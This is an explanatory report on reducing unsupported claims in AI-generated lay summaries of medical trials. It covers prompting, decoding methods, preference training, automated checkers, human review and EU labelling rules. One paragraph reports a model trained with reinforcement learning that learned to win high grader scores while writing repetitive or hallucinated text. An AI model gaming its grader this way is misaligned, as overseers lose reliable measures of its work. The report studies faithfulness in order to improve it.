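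## Which ways of writing the summary reduce unsupported claims?

Detailed instructions, a planning step and a second draft each seem to make current models' summaries slightly more faithful. Most of the larger reported gains come from small or old models, or from studies that used the same kind of checker to guide the revision and to measure its success. Some methods also make summaries vaguer or remove useful background. Few of the experiments used lay summaries, so a publisher would have to extrapolate from results on news, hospital notes or answers to questions.

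### Instructions

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for a faithful summary, but a vague request can increase unsupported claims. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled. This may be partly because the instruction doesn't define an inaccuracy. For example, "Drug A lowers blood pressure in older people" goes beyond a trial's results, but nobody could show it to be false, so it arguably complies.

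Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of five leading models from spring 2026, and found that more detailed instructions led to better-rated model summaries. In an experiment on 120 of the documents, they varied how the models wrote and asked people to rate the results alongside the human summary. The standard prompt gave guidance on the subject, criteria for a good summary and an output format. For four of the five collections, it also forbade adding information. The alternative prompt was a single sentence asking for a summary. The table shows the share of comparisons that the human summary won, so lower is better for the models.

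| How the models wrote | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence prompt | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| Detailed prompt | 68% | 71% | 49% |
| Detailed prompt, listing the main claims first | 65% | 66% | 54% |
| Detailed prompt, then correcting the draft | 64% | 69% | 56% |

The detailed prompt reduced the human writers' share of wins for faithfulness by six points, and it is easy to reuse once someone has written it. In the third row, the models also had to list the three to five most important claims and find the evidence for each before writing, which is a looser version of selecting passages first. These extra steps seem to have made the summaries more informative but less concise. Human summaries still won most comparisons for faithfulness under every condition. With only 120 documents, differences of three or four points could be due to chance. The figures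 are also averages over all five collections, only one of which was for a general audience.

The detailed prompt combined many instructions, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Neither study isolated the instruction that seems most useful for a trial summary, which is to keep the population, the numbers and the uncertainty. For drug A, it might produce this:

> In a 12-week trial of adults aged 60 to 75, drug A lowered systolic blood pressure by 6 mmHg more than a dummy pill did. The researchers did not measure strokes.

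This version fixes the overgeneralisation, and an editor can quickly check whether the model followed the instruction. But it is harder to read, because the first sentence has 25 words instead of the original eight and includes a unit that few lay readers know. An instruction also doesn't guarantee that every claim will be supported. When Williams told models to use only the trial record, unsupported claims were still the most common fault.

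### Temperature and length

In the invented probabilities for drug A, "lower" had a 70% chance of following "Drug A helps to", and "prevent" had a 20% chance. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely word, so it would never pick "prevent" here. But if "prevent" were the most likely word, the software would pick it every time. A low temperature therefore removes a model's occasional errors but not the ones it makes consistently.

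The evidence on temperature is mixed. Peters and Chin-Yee found much lower odds of a generalised conclusion at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Liu and colleagues compared the same two settings, and the human writers' share of wins for faithfulness barely changed, from 68% to 69%. The first study counted broad wording and the second asked for a general rating of faithfulness, so both results could be right.

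How software picks words can matter much more for small models. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, compared several methods on one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, which they scored with AlignScore, the entailment-based checker described earlier. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 67 out of 100 when the software drew words at random according to their probabilities, and 84 when it always took the most likely word. It reached 86 with beam search, which develops several candidate sentences at once and keeps the most likely one overall. Liu and colleagues' software excluded the least likely words even at the higher temperatures, which may be one reason they saw so little effect.

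Roig argues that a temperature of 0 can increase hallucination for most models. In tests of question answering, 0 gave the lowest rate of invented answers in 42 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and a higher setting gave the lowest rate in the other 48. But Roig tried three higher settings. If temperature made no difference, one of those three would come out best about 75% of the time, but Roig observed only 53%. The count is therefore poor evidence against using 0. *Grounded Optimization* (2026), on software that rewrites personal documents, also reports slightly fewer errors at higher temperatures, but the number of errors varied so much between documents that the trend may be due to chance.

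Roig's stronger objection is that a temperature of 0 makes some models repeat themselves without stopping when the source is very long. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59% of responses at a temperature of 0 and in 0.05% at a temperature of 1. Few trial reports are close to that long, so a low temperature is a reasonable default for summarizing them.

A shorter summary has fewer claims that could be wrong, and its ending may be more faithful to the source. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) divided summaries by Llama 3.1 8B into fifths and scored each for faithfulness. For Wikipedia texts of about 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.80 in the first fifth to 0.63 in the last. However, a short summary may also become less faithful towards its end, and shortening may remove qualifiers.

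### Background from outside the source

A model that explains a term such as "systolic blood pressure" from memory may get it wrong. Software can instead retrieve a textbook passage and put it in the prompt next to the trial report, which gives the model a sound definition to copy. But the model may attribute findings from retrieved texts to the wrong trial or drug. For example, a search for drug A might return the abstract of another trial, in which drug B reduced strokes. The model could then write that drug A prevents strokes, and a checker that accepts support from any of the supplied texts might approve the sentence.

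The measured benefit of adding retrieved text is very small. When Williams added related abstracts to trial records, the average entailment score rose by only 0.0125, and the checker that produced it had failed to track unsupported claims. Retrieved text also lengthens the input, which can reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens among the 26 models that Roig tested at both lengths. A few definitions would add far less text than that.

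A glossary of approved definitions would avoid most of the risk of misattribution. An expert checks each definition once, and software inserts it unchanged whenever the term appears, so the model never writes it. A template can also keep the background apart from the findings:

> **What the trial found:** Drug A lowered systolic blood pressure by 6 mmHg more than a dummy pill did, in adults aged 60 to 75 over 12 weeks.
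>
> **Background, not from this trial:** Systolic blood pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a reading. High blood pressure strains the heart.

None of these experiments tested a glossary or a template of this kind, so the case for them rests on how they work. Background seems a good place to look for improvement, because explanation claims scored much worse than simplification claims in the test of GPT-5.2's ordinary lay summaries, even if that test scored true explanations too low.

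The main drawback of fixed definitions is the labour they require. The abstracts in the PLABA competition each contained about 26 difficult terms, so a publisher that covers many subjects would need a large glossary and someone to keep it current. Some terms also change meaning with context. "Remission" means something different in a leukaemia trial than in a depression trial, and software that inserted the wrong definition would add an error that carried an expert's approval. Fixed definitions also can't adapt to a particular reader, and readers of personalised summaries most appreciated the explanations of unfamiliar concepts.

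### When the source does not report something

The drug A report states that the trial did not measure strokes. A summary can repeat this in place of the invented benefit, but "drug A does not prevent strokes" would be another unsupported claim.

Models don't always follow instructions to report such gaps. GPT-4o often wrote a summary of a missing topic even when its instructions included a phrase for declining. The choice of model may matter more than the instruction. In Roig's tests, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B answered 91.5% and 90.2% of questions correctly when the facts were present. When the facts were missing, GLM 4.5 Air invented an answer 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B did so 49.5% of the time. These were each model's best results at any temperature. A publisher that tests models only on facts present in a report would miss this difference.

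A template can reduce guessing by making "not reported" the default. For each outcome, software would print that phrase unless the model supplied a quotation and the software found it in the source. But if the model overlooks the side effects in a long table, the summary will say that they were not reported, which is itself an unsupported claim and could reassure a patient who ought to be cautious. Even GLM 4.5 Air got more than 8% of the questions about facts in the documents wrong, though Roig's figure doesn't separate missed facts from other mistakes. A long list of unmeasured outcomes would also bury the finding, so an editor would have to decide which gaps matter to readers.

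### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding adjusts the balance between the source and the model's training more directly than instructions do. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) proposed running the model twice for every word, once with the source and once without it, and favouring the words that the source makes more likely. *PrefixNLI* (2025), which used the method as a baseline, replaced the document with "[Text omitted]" for the run without the source.

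The model gives every possible next word a score, which software then converts into a probability. The method adjusts the score like this:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the source − a × score without the source.

If a is 0, nothing changes. Shi and colleagues set a to 0.5 for summaries. The table applies that value to the invented probabilities for the word after "Drug A helps to". The natural logarithm of each probability can be used as the score.

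| Next word | Score with the source | Score without the source | Adjusted score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lower | −0.36 | −1.05 | −0.01 | 70% | 83% |
| prevent | −1.61 | −0.92 | −1.96 | 20% | 12% |
| all others | −2.30 | −1.39 | −2.76 | 10% | 5% |

For "prevent", the calculation is 1.5 × (−1.61) − 0.5 × (−0.92) = −1.96. To get the new probabilities, the software raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each adjusted score, which gives 0.99, 0.14 and 0.06. It then divides each result by their total. The source had already made "prevent" less likely, and the method lowers its probability further by exaggerating that difference.

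Context-aware decoding can also make an unsupported word more likely, because it amplifies the source's effect on each word's probability, whether or not the source supports the resulting sentence. After "Drug A helps to prevent", the probability of "strokes" was 45% without the source and 55% with it, because the report's note about unmeasured strokes contains the word. Context-aware decoding raises the probability further, to 60%. The probability of the whole phrase "prevent strokes" still falls, from 11% to about 7%.

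The original experiments found large gains, but on models that are now obsolete. For LLaMA 30B, the score from a classifier trained to recognise faithful summaries rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on one set of news articles and from 47.7 to 66.4 on another. In one example, ordinary decoding gave a deceased Irish actor's age as 82. Shi and colleagues describe text like this as absent from the article, and their method produced a sentence without the age.

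*Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (Xu, 2023) repeated the experiment with eight models and included questions about biomedical abstracts. On those questions, the gains nearly disappeared for better-trained models. The original LLaMA 7B improved from 79.5 to 86.4 on the same classifier, but a version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions stayed at 97.5, and two Flan-T5 models got slightly worse. The classifier may also have been unable to detect an improvement when scores were already this close to 100.

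Xu also found that the method slowed writing from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds per token, because the model had to run twice. Raising *a* from 0 to 0.5 on the biomedical questions increased the average faithfulness score from 89.1 to 93.3, but the answers shared fewer words with human-written ones. Xu suspects that this is because people had reworded the source heavily. This is a concern for lay summaries, since the method could favour the source's "placebo" over "dummy pill" and suppress helpful background along with invented results.

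A recent successor might make that problem worse. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the score of every word that appears in the source. In one version, the bonus is larger when the source has more influence on the model's predictions. With Llama 3 8B, this version scored 66.9 on BBC articles, compared with 45.8 for context-aware decoding. The main comparison leaves out ordinary decoding, so it doesn't show how much either method improves on it. Both methods need access to the scores of all possible next words, so they are practical for someone running an open model but not for someone using a chatbot.

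### Training on faithful summaries

Developers can also use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model itself on pairs of summaries to favour the more faithful one. Ye and colleagues automated the expensive step of deciding which summary in each pair is more faithful. Their models wrote two similar summaries of each document, and two weak checkers scored them. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% to 40% of pairs where the checkers disagreed about which summary was better, then trained the models on the rest.

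The table shows results for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o mini, judging on accuracy, detail and readability, rated the newly trained model's summary above the earlier version's.

| Model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | New version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2% |
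| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0% |

BART, a small model from before the chatbot era, gained the most. It had previously learned from the BBC journalists' own sentences, and its large gain fits the idea that those sentences had taught it to add material. GPT-J had also learned from them and gained 16 points. Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 had not, and they gained little.

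In the preference comparisons, the judge tended to choose the older versions because they gave more detail. The newly trained models left details out and so had fewer chances to be wrong. A summary stating only that drug A "affects blood pressure" would pass any check against the source but would be nearly useless to a patient. The faithfulness scores are also only partly independent of the training. AlignScore was not one of the two checkers used in training, but it relies on entailment, as does SummaC, which was one of them, so both may miss the same errors.

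Training a model on general preferences can increase unsupported claims. On summaries of Reddit posts, Ye and colleagues found that training BART on people's overall preferences lowered its AlignScore from 84.9 to 73.1. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for factual errors in general. Ordinary preference training raised Qwen2 7B's hallucination rate from 18.2% to 23.8%, while training that also accounted for factual accuracy cut Qwen3 8B's rate from 42.4% to 8.4% and made it slightly less helpful. These hallucination rates may not apply to summaries.

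A model can also learn to get high scores from its grader without improving. In *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained to imitate a stronger one sometimes wrote repetitive or hallucinated text that the stronger model still scored highly. The researchers added a final stage in which GPT-4.1 chose between pairs of summaries, and report that this reduced the hallucinations, though errors that GPT-4.1 misses could remain.

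### Draft, check and revise

A publisher that can't retrain a model can still check its draft and have the faulty parts rewritten. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, built a system of this kind for clinical records:

1. Software selects the sentences of the record that seem most important.
2. A model drafts a summary from them.
3. A detector checks each sentence of the draft against the full record. It measures how much the model attended to the source while writing the sentence, and a prompted model judges whether the record explicitly supports it.
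4. A model rewrites the flagged sentences.
5. The system repeats the last two steps until it finds no new problems, the attention measure settles or it reaches a limit.

In one example, the detector flagged two errors in a summary. The record described a patient whose headaches had begun 10 days earlier, but the summary called the patient a "10-year-old male". It also presented a possible benign tumour as definite, although the laboratory result was still pending.

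The average improvement was modest. A model judge rated hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (major), and the system averaged 1.88 on hospital notes, against 2.11 for Llama 3.2 3B alone. On conversations between doctors and patients, it averaged 2.08 against 2.20. Coherence on the hospital notes fell from 4.38 to 3.88 out of 5, while completeness rose slightly. The detector and the judge were both language models prompted to find claims the record did not support, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

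The difference was much larger in a survey of 23 people with varied academic and clinical backgrounds, who rated the severity of hallucination at about 3.9 for the original drafts and 2.0 for the revised ones. But they saw only three cases, and all three original drafts contained hallucinations. The survey therefore shows that the system can repair a bad draft, but gives little evidence of how much it improves a typical one.

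The first step, selecting sentences, is also doubtful. The formula as printed gives every sentence the same score, because a model's attention weights add up to 1 for each word, so the software presumably does something that the paper doesn't describe. Even with a working formula, selection is risky because the model that rewrites flagged sentences receives only what the first step selects. If that step had dropped the note that nobody measured strokes, the model could not have restored it.

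*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a method that checks news summaries against outside sources as well as the article. Two models from different companies read the first 2,000 characters of the article, extracts from Wikipedia and web search results, then rate how strongly this evidence contradicts each claim in the summary. If the average rating is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a third model, Qwen-Plus, changes as few words as possible to correct the claim.

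Qwen-Plus was used both to correct the summaries and to score their factuality. On 100 summaries, 57 of which had a planted error, the average score rose from 81 to 82 out of 100. A separate entailment model, not used in the revision, also showed a small improvement. Its average score for agreement with the correct version rose from 21 to 25 among the summaries with errors, compared with 84 for the sound summaries. Three or four complete corrections among the 57 could account for that rise. The system left the sound summaries unchanged, which is valuable, but it took about a minute per summary and missed most of the errors.

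Three people with training in journalism or related fields rated 50 pairs of summaries, and the average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. It is hard to see how so few edits could raise the average that much. Unchanged summaries should get about the same rating both times, and even if two of the 50 had gone from the lowest rating to the highest, the average would have risen by only 0.16.

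The two systems would treat the drug A summary differently. The detector in *AgenticSum* is instructed to reject anything that requires inference or medical knowledge, so it should flag both the stroke sentence and the heart sentence. That is sensible for a hospital record, but it would remove the explanations from a lay summary. Xie and Ni's system looks for contradictions. It would probably keep the stroke sentence, because the drug A report doesn't contradict it and Wikipedia would support the claim that lowering blood pressure helps to prevent strokes. A system for lay summaries would need separate checks for findings and for background, as PlainQAFact has.

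The last row of Liu and colleagues' results provides the best evidence on current models because people rated the summaries. Each model checked its draft against the source for inaccuracies, omissions and unjustified statements, then wrote a new version. After this revision, the human writers' share of wins over the models for faithfulness fell from 68% to 64%. The researchers suspect that the models tended to drop low-confidence content, sometimes reducing coverage. Revising also requires another run of the model, and the revised summaries were less concise.

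*Grounded Optimization* contains an extreme case of software checking its own work. At a temperature of 0, the software counted 55 errors of one type without its safeguards and none with them. The paper acknowledges that the second count had to be zero, because the safeguards removed exactly what the detector counted.

A less extreme version of this can affect any system that removes what its checker flags. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and the checker performs at GauntletScore's average rates. It would catch 85 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flag 161 of the 890 supported ones. Deleting everything flagged would leave 754 claims, 25 of them unsupported, and so reduce the unsupported rate from 11% to 3.3%. But the same checker would measure the rate as zero, because it had already accepted every remaining claim. The summaries would also lose 18% of their supported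 claims. Rewriting the flagged claims instead could keep some of these, but each rewrite could introduce new errors.

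## What can human review catch, and how should it be organised?

Human review is often the last check before publication, but reviewers miss many errors. In the experiment closest to lay summaries, doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty messages that a model had drafted for patients. A publisher therefore needs to know both how many errors its reviewers find and how many they miss. Nobody seems to have tested a complete review process for lay summaries, so advice on organising one has to draw on studies of clinical notes, medical images and answers to medical questions.

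### What doctors found in 12,999 sentences

The 1.47% hallucination rate used earlier to illustrate false alarms comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They recruited 50 doctors to check 450 clinical notes, nearly all written by GPT-4 from transcripts of consultations. Two doctors read each note and marked every sentence that the transcript didn't support, as well as relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. For each sentence they checked, the screen highlighted the closest matches in the other text. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

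| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues counted an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a reviewer who looked only for invented statements would have missed most of the major errors.

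Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, which deny something established in the consultation. The researchers worried most about negations because they usually appeared in the plan for the patient's care, where a colleague might act on them.

The researchers then rated the major errors on a scale adapted from the rules for medical devices. It combines the likelihood of an error, from under 1% to over 90%, with five levels of harm, from a minor injury or brief upset to one patient to death or permanent incapacity for several. The same injury ranks higher if it affects more than one person. A mistake could therefore rank higher in a published lay summary, which thousands of people may read, than in a clinical note, which concerns a single patient.

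The 1.47% rate shouldn't be applied to lay summaries, because these notes were for professionals and the prompts told the model to add nothing, so it had no background to explain. The rate is also the lowest in the published range for medical summaries, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, gives as 1.47% to 61.6%. It is an average over 18 experiments with 25 notes each, and one experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

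### How the prompts changed the results

Most of the experiments varied the instructions or the steps for writing a note. The table compares three of them.

| How GPT-4 wrote 25 notes | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised template and stricter style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List of facts extracted first | 25 | 47 | 188 |

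The stricter rules required the model to avoid generalising terms, keep quantities, include important negative findings and write "unknown" where the transcript gave no answer. These rules would also suit trial summaries. The fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be chance, but the fall in omissions is more convincing. The template changed at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

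Extracting facts first made the notes much worse, although listing the main claims first seemed to help newer models slightly in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The notes may have been worse because GPT-4 wrote them from the list, without the context of the conversation. In a separate series with a fixed output format, better instructions cut major omissions from 61 to 0, but hallucinations only from 4 to 3.

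All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which used the original prompts in its product. They also seem to have improved the prompts on the same transcripts they used to measure the improvement, so the best results may not hold for new consultations.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study were checking each sentence for errors. Reviewers doing their ordinary work do worse. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which doctors reviewed model-drafted replies to patients. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 participants missed each error. Those figures imply that only about 20 doctors took part, so the exact rate is uncertain, but review would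 be a weak safeguard even if doctors missed only half of the errors.

Part of the explanation may be that people defer to a suggestion already in front of them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Reading an image is a different task from checking a sentence, but a fluent draft may influence a reviewer in a similar way.

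People can be good at correcting errors that are noticeable from the text alone. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition software often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence. The sentence about drug A and strokes makes sense as written, so nothing in it prompts a reviewer to check it.

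Omissions are hard to catch because they leave nothing on the page to question. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite a detection rate of 50.4% for human reviewers who had the source alongside. Software does worse. They gave model judges pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design, when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

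The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. It still missed most of the incomplete notes, but a human reviewer could use the same method. For drug A, the list would include the participants' ages, the comparison with a placebo and the fact that nobody measured strokes.

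Fatigue is probably also a problem when errors are rare. At the rates Asgari and colleagues found, a reviewer would read about five notes, or 155 sentences, for every major hallucination. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, 12 of the 40 cases had a wrong suggestion. None of these experiments varied the error rate, so they can't show how quickly attention declines.

### When experts disagree

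Competent reviewers can also disagree because they apply different standards. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier count of one error and four omissions per clinician-written note. Fox and colleagues audited clinicians' notes from the same collection of consultations and found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note, with at least one in every note. Their test of completeness was much stricter, and a concise, useful note could fail it.

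Written criteria seem to help graders agree. When two models graded the severity of missing details without guidance, their agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate test, a different pair of models using a written rubric reached 0.66. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to 32 findings between them, matching the existing grade in 25 cases and never differing by more than one grade. A publisher of lay summaries would need written rules for at least background facts, changes of tense and missing qualifiers, because researchers disagree about how to treat all three.

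### Dividing the work

Thorough comparison takes time, and nobody has measured how much time a lay summary needs. *For the record* reports an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a clinical note. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics, model-written drafts often missed clinical context and could add to the editing. It therefore makes sense to give each part of the review to whoever does it best.

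Software can rank the claims by risk. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a checker examined answers from four versions of a question-answering system, and an expert audit then classified the flagged items.

| Versions in which the checker flagged the item | Items | True hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 13 (26%) |
| 2 | 35 | 8 (23%) |
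| 3 | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| 4 | 55 | 31 (56%) |

An expert who began with the items flagged in all four versions would find 31 of the 59 hallucinations after reading about a third of the list. This order helps an expert decide what to read first, but skipping the rest of the list would miss the other 28. The audit covered only flagged items, so it does not measure how many hallucinations the checker missed.

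Most of the errors were near-misses. Wrong numerical thresholds made up 42%, and another 24% changed the strength or logic of a recommendation. Software that ranks the claims in a lay summary for review could start with numbers, advice and statements about who benefits. Cochrane already splits the checking of machine translations between software, which checks numbers and terminology, and people, who look closely at the riskier sections and record recurring errors.

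A subject expert should then check every claim against the source, and check that the summary includes each important fact from the source. For drug A, the expert should reject the stroke sentence and label the heart sentence as background. It may be wise for experts to record their own verdict before they see the software's, given how wrong suggestions affected the radiologists, although they would then have to look at some claims twice.

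Lay readers can't be expected to find unsupported claims, but they can show how they understand the text. An expert may approve "Drug A lowers blood pressure in older people" because experts tend to read such statements more narrowly than the public does. If an 85-year-old test reader says the drug would work for her, the editor knows the sentence needs the age range of the people tested. Open questions such as "Who was this tested on?" are more useful than asking whether the summary was clear, because clarity ratings are a poor measure of comprehension. The expert then has to check any sentence the editor rewrites after this test.

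Human checkers found and corrected numerical errors in the AI-assisted summaries before the trial reported in *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (2026). The trial's 453 participants were judging the combined work of a model and its reviewers, so a publisher that skipped the checks couldn't count on the same results.

### How many summaries to check

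A publisher with thousands of summaries may want to check a random sample thoroughly instead of checking all of them quickly. Suppose experts check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no errors. If the true share of faulty summaries is *p*, the chance of that result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If 1% of the publisher's summaries contained an error, the chance of the experts finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or just under 5%. So if they find none, the publisher can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its summaries contain an error. Dividing 3 by the number of summaries checked gives approximately the same upper limit. If the experts find one faulty summary, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with two it is about 2.1%.

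This calculation assumes that the experts catch every faulty summary. If they catch only a third, as the doctors did with the replies to patients, they would find faults in 1% of summaries when the true rate was 3%. Finding no faults in a sample of 300 would then show only that the true rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below about 1%, the publisher would need about 900 summaries in which the experts found no faults. Two reviewers who each catch a third of the faulty summaries would together catch 56%, if they work separately and don't tend to miss the same ones.

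A publisher could test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in the summaries they check. This would also make errors more common, which might help reviewers stay alert. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test would probably overestimate how well reviewers catch real errors. Someone would also have to remove the planted errors before publication.

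Three hundred summaries are too many to start with. By the rough estimate given earlier, up to a quarter of lay summaries with 13 claims could contain an error. At that rate, seven or eight of the first 30 would be faulty, and the publisher would know to fix the process before checking more. If all 30 were clean, the upper limit on the share of summaries with errors would be about 10%.

A publisher that changes the model, prompt or procedure needs a new sample, because the old one describes only the system that produced it. Hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' notes rose from 9 to 54 when the researchers added the fact-extraction step, although the model was the same. Companies also update the models behind their chatbots, so a publisher that relies on a sample should use a fixed version, as Asgari and colleagues did. The sources have to stay similar too, since three hundred clean summaries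 of short drug trials are poor evidence about summaries of tax guidance.

### What the rules require

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 requires the sponsor of a drug trial to submit a summary of the results that lay people can understand, normally within a year of the trial's end. An annex lists the summary's contents, including the number and ages of the participants, the adverse reactions and the overall results. Reviewers can use the list to check for omissions, but a summary could cover every item and still contain unsupported claims.

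Cochrane lets authors use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. Authors remain responsible for the result and should declare any use of AI in drafting a plain-language summary, according to *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). Cochrane's March 2026 guidance puts drafting a review's protocol with a chatbot in the category "human verification required", which typically means that a person reads the whole output and corrects it where necessary. A lay summary presumably needs at least as much checking, since its readers are less able to spot a mistake.

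Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, organisations must label AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, including public health. The label isn't required if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Fines for breaching these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

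In guidelines dated 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explains what counts as review. People with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, and fact-checking is the minimum. Spell-checking, automated review and approval at a glance don't count. If an AI makes substantive changes after an editor has signed off, the exception to labelling no longer applies. A publisher that has an expert check a summary and then asks a model to simplify it would have to review it again or label it.

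These rules are weaker than they may look. They let a publisher add a label instead of reviewing the summary, but in Sim and colleagues' memory experiment, telling readers that an AI wrote a summary made no difference to how many accepted a false detail. "Fact-checking" may also miss unsupported claims, because a claim can be true without being a finding of the trial. The guidelines also exclude news summaries that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for them, although many people now get summaries this way.

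### Reporting errors after publication

Nobody can review a chatbot's summary before the user reads it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) that the resulting harm is also hard to trace. They describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what advice he had received.

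DeVerna and colleagues propose a system like the one for reporting drug side effects. Users would have a right to the record of their health conversations with AI and could show it to a doctor. Someone would collect and investigate reports of harmful answers, which could reveal patterns that no single doctor would notice. AI companies would disclose the problems they find, and independent researchers would have access to the systems in use.

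The proposal would help most with errors that somebody notices. A patient who wrongly believes that drug A prevents strokes has no reason to report anything, and DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that fluent errors rarely lead to complaints. Sampling is a better way to estimate the error rate, because nobody would know how many faulty answers went unreported. Access to health conversations also raises privacy problems, and the proposal does not specify who should see what.

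They also recommend that AI systems answer health questions only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. That would keep out bad sources, but in Google's AI Overviews the credibility of the cited sites was almost unrelated to how faithfully the overviews reported their content.

Court rulings may make companies more careful. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about certain publishers in its AI Overviews. According to DeVerna and colleagues, the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they combine and rewrite material instead of pointing to it. It also rejected the argument that telling users to verify the results removes Google's responsibility. The ruling is preliminary and concerned reputations, not health, but the same reasoning could apply to any summary that misreports its source.

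Publishers of fixed lay summaries can do much of this without waiting for new laws. They can print a contact address for errors and keep the source, the prompt, the model version and the reviewer's changes for each summary. If a reader reports the stroke sentence, an editor can find out whether the model or a person added it, and search for the same mistake in other summaries from the same set-up. A dated correction will reach later readers, but probably few of those who have already read the page and remember the false claim.
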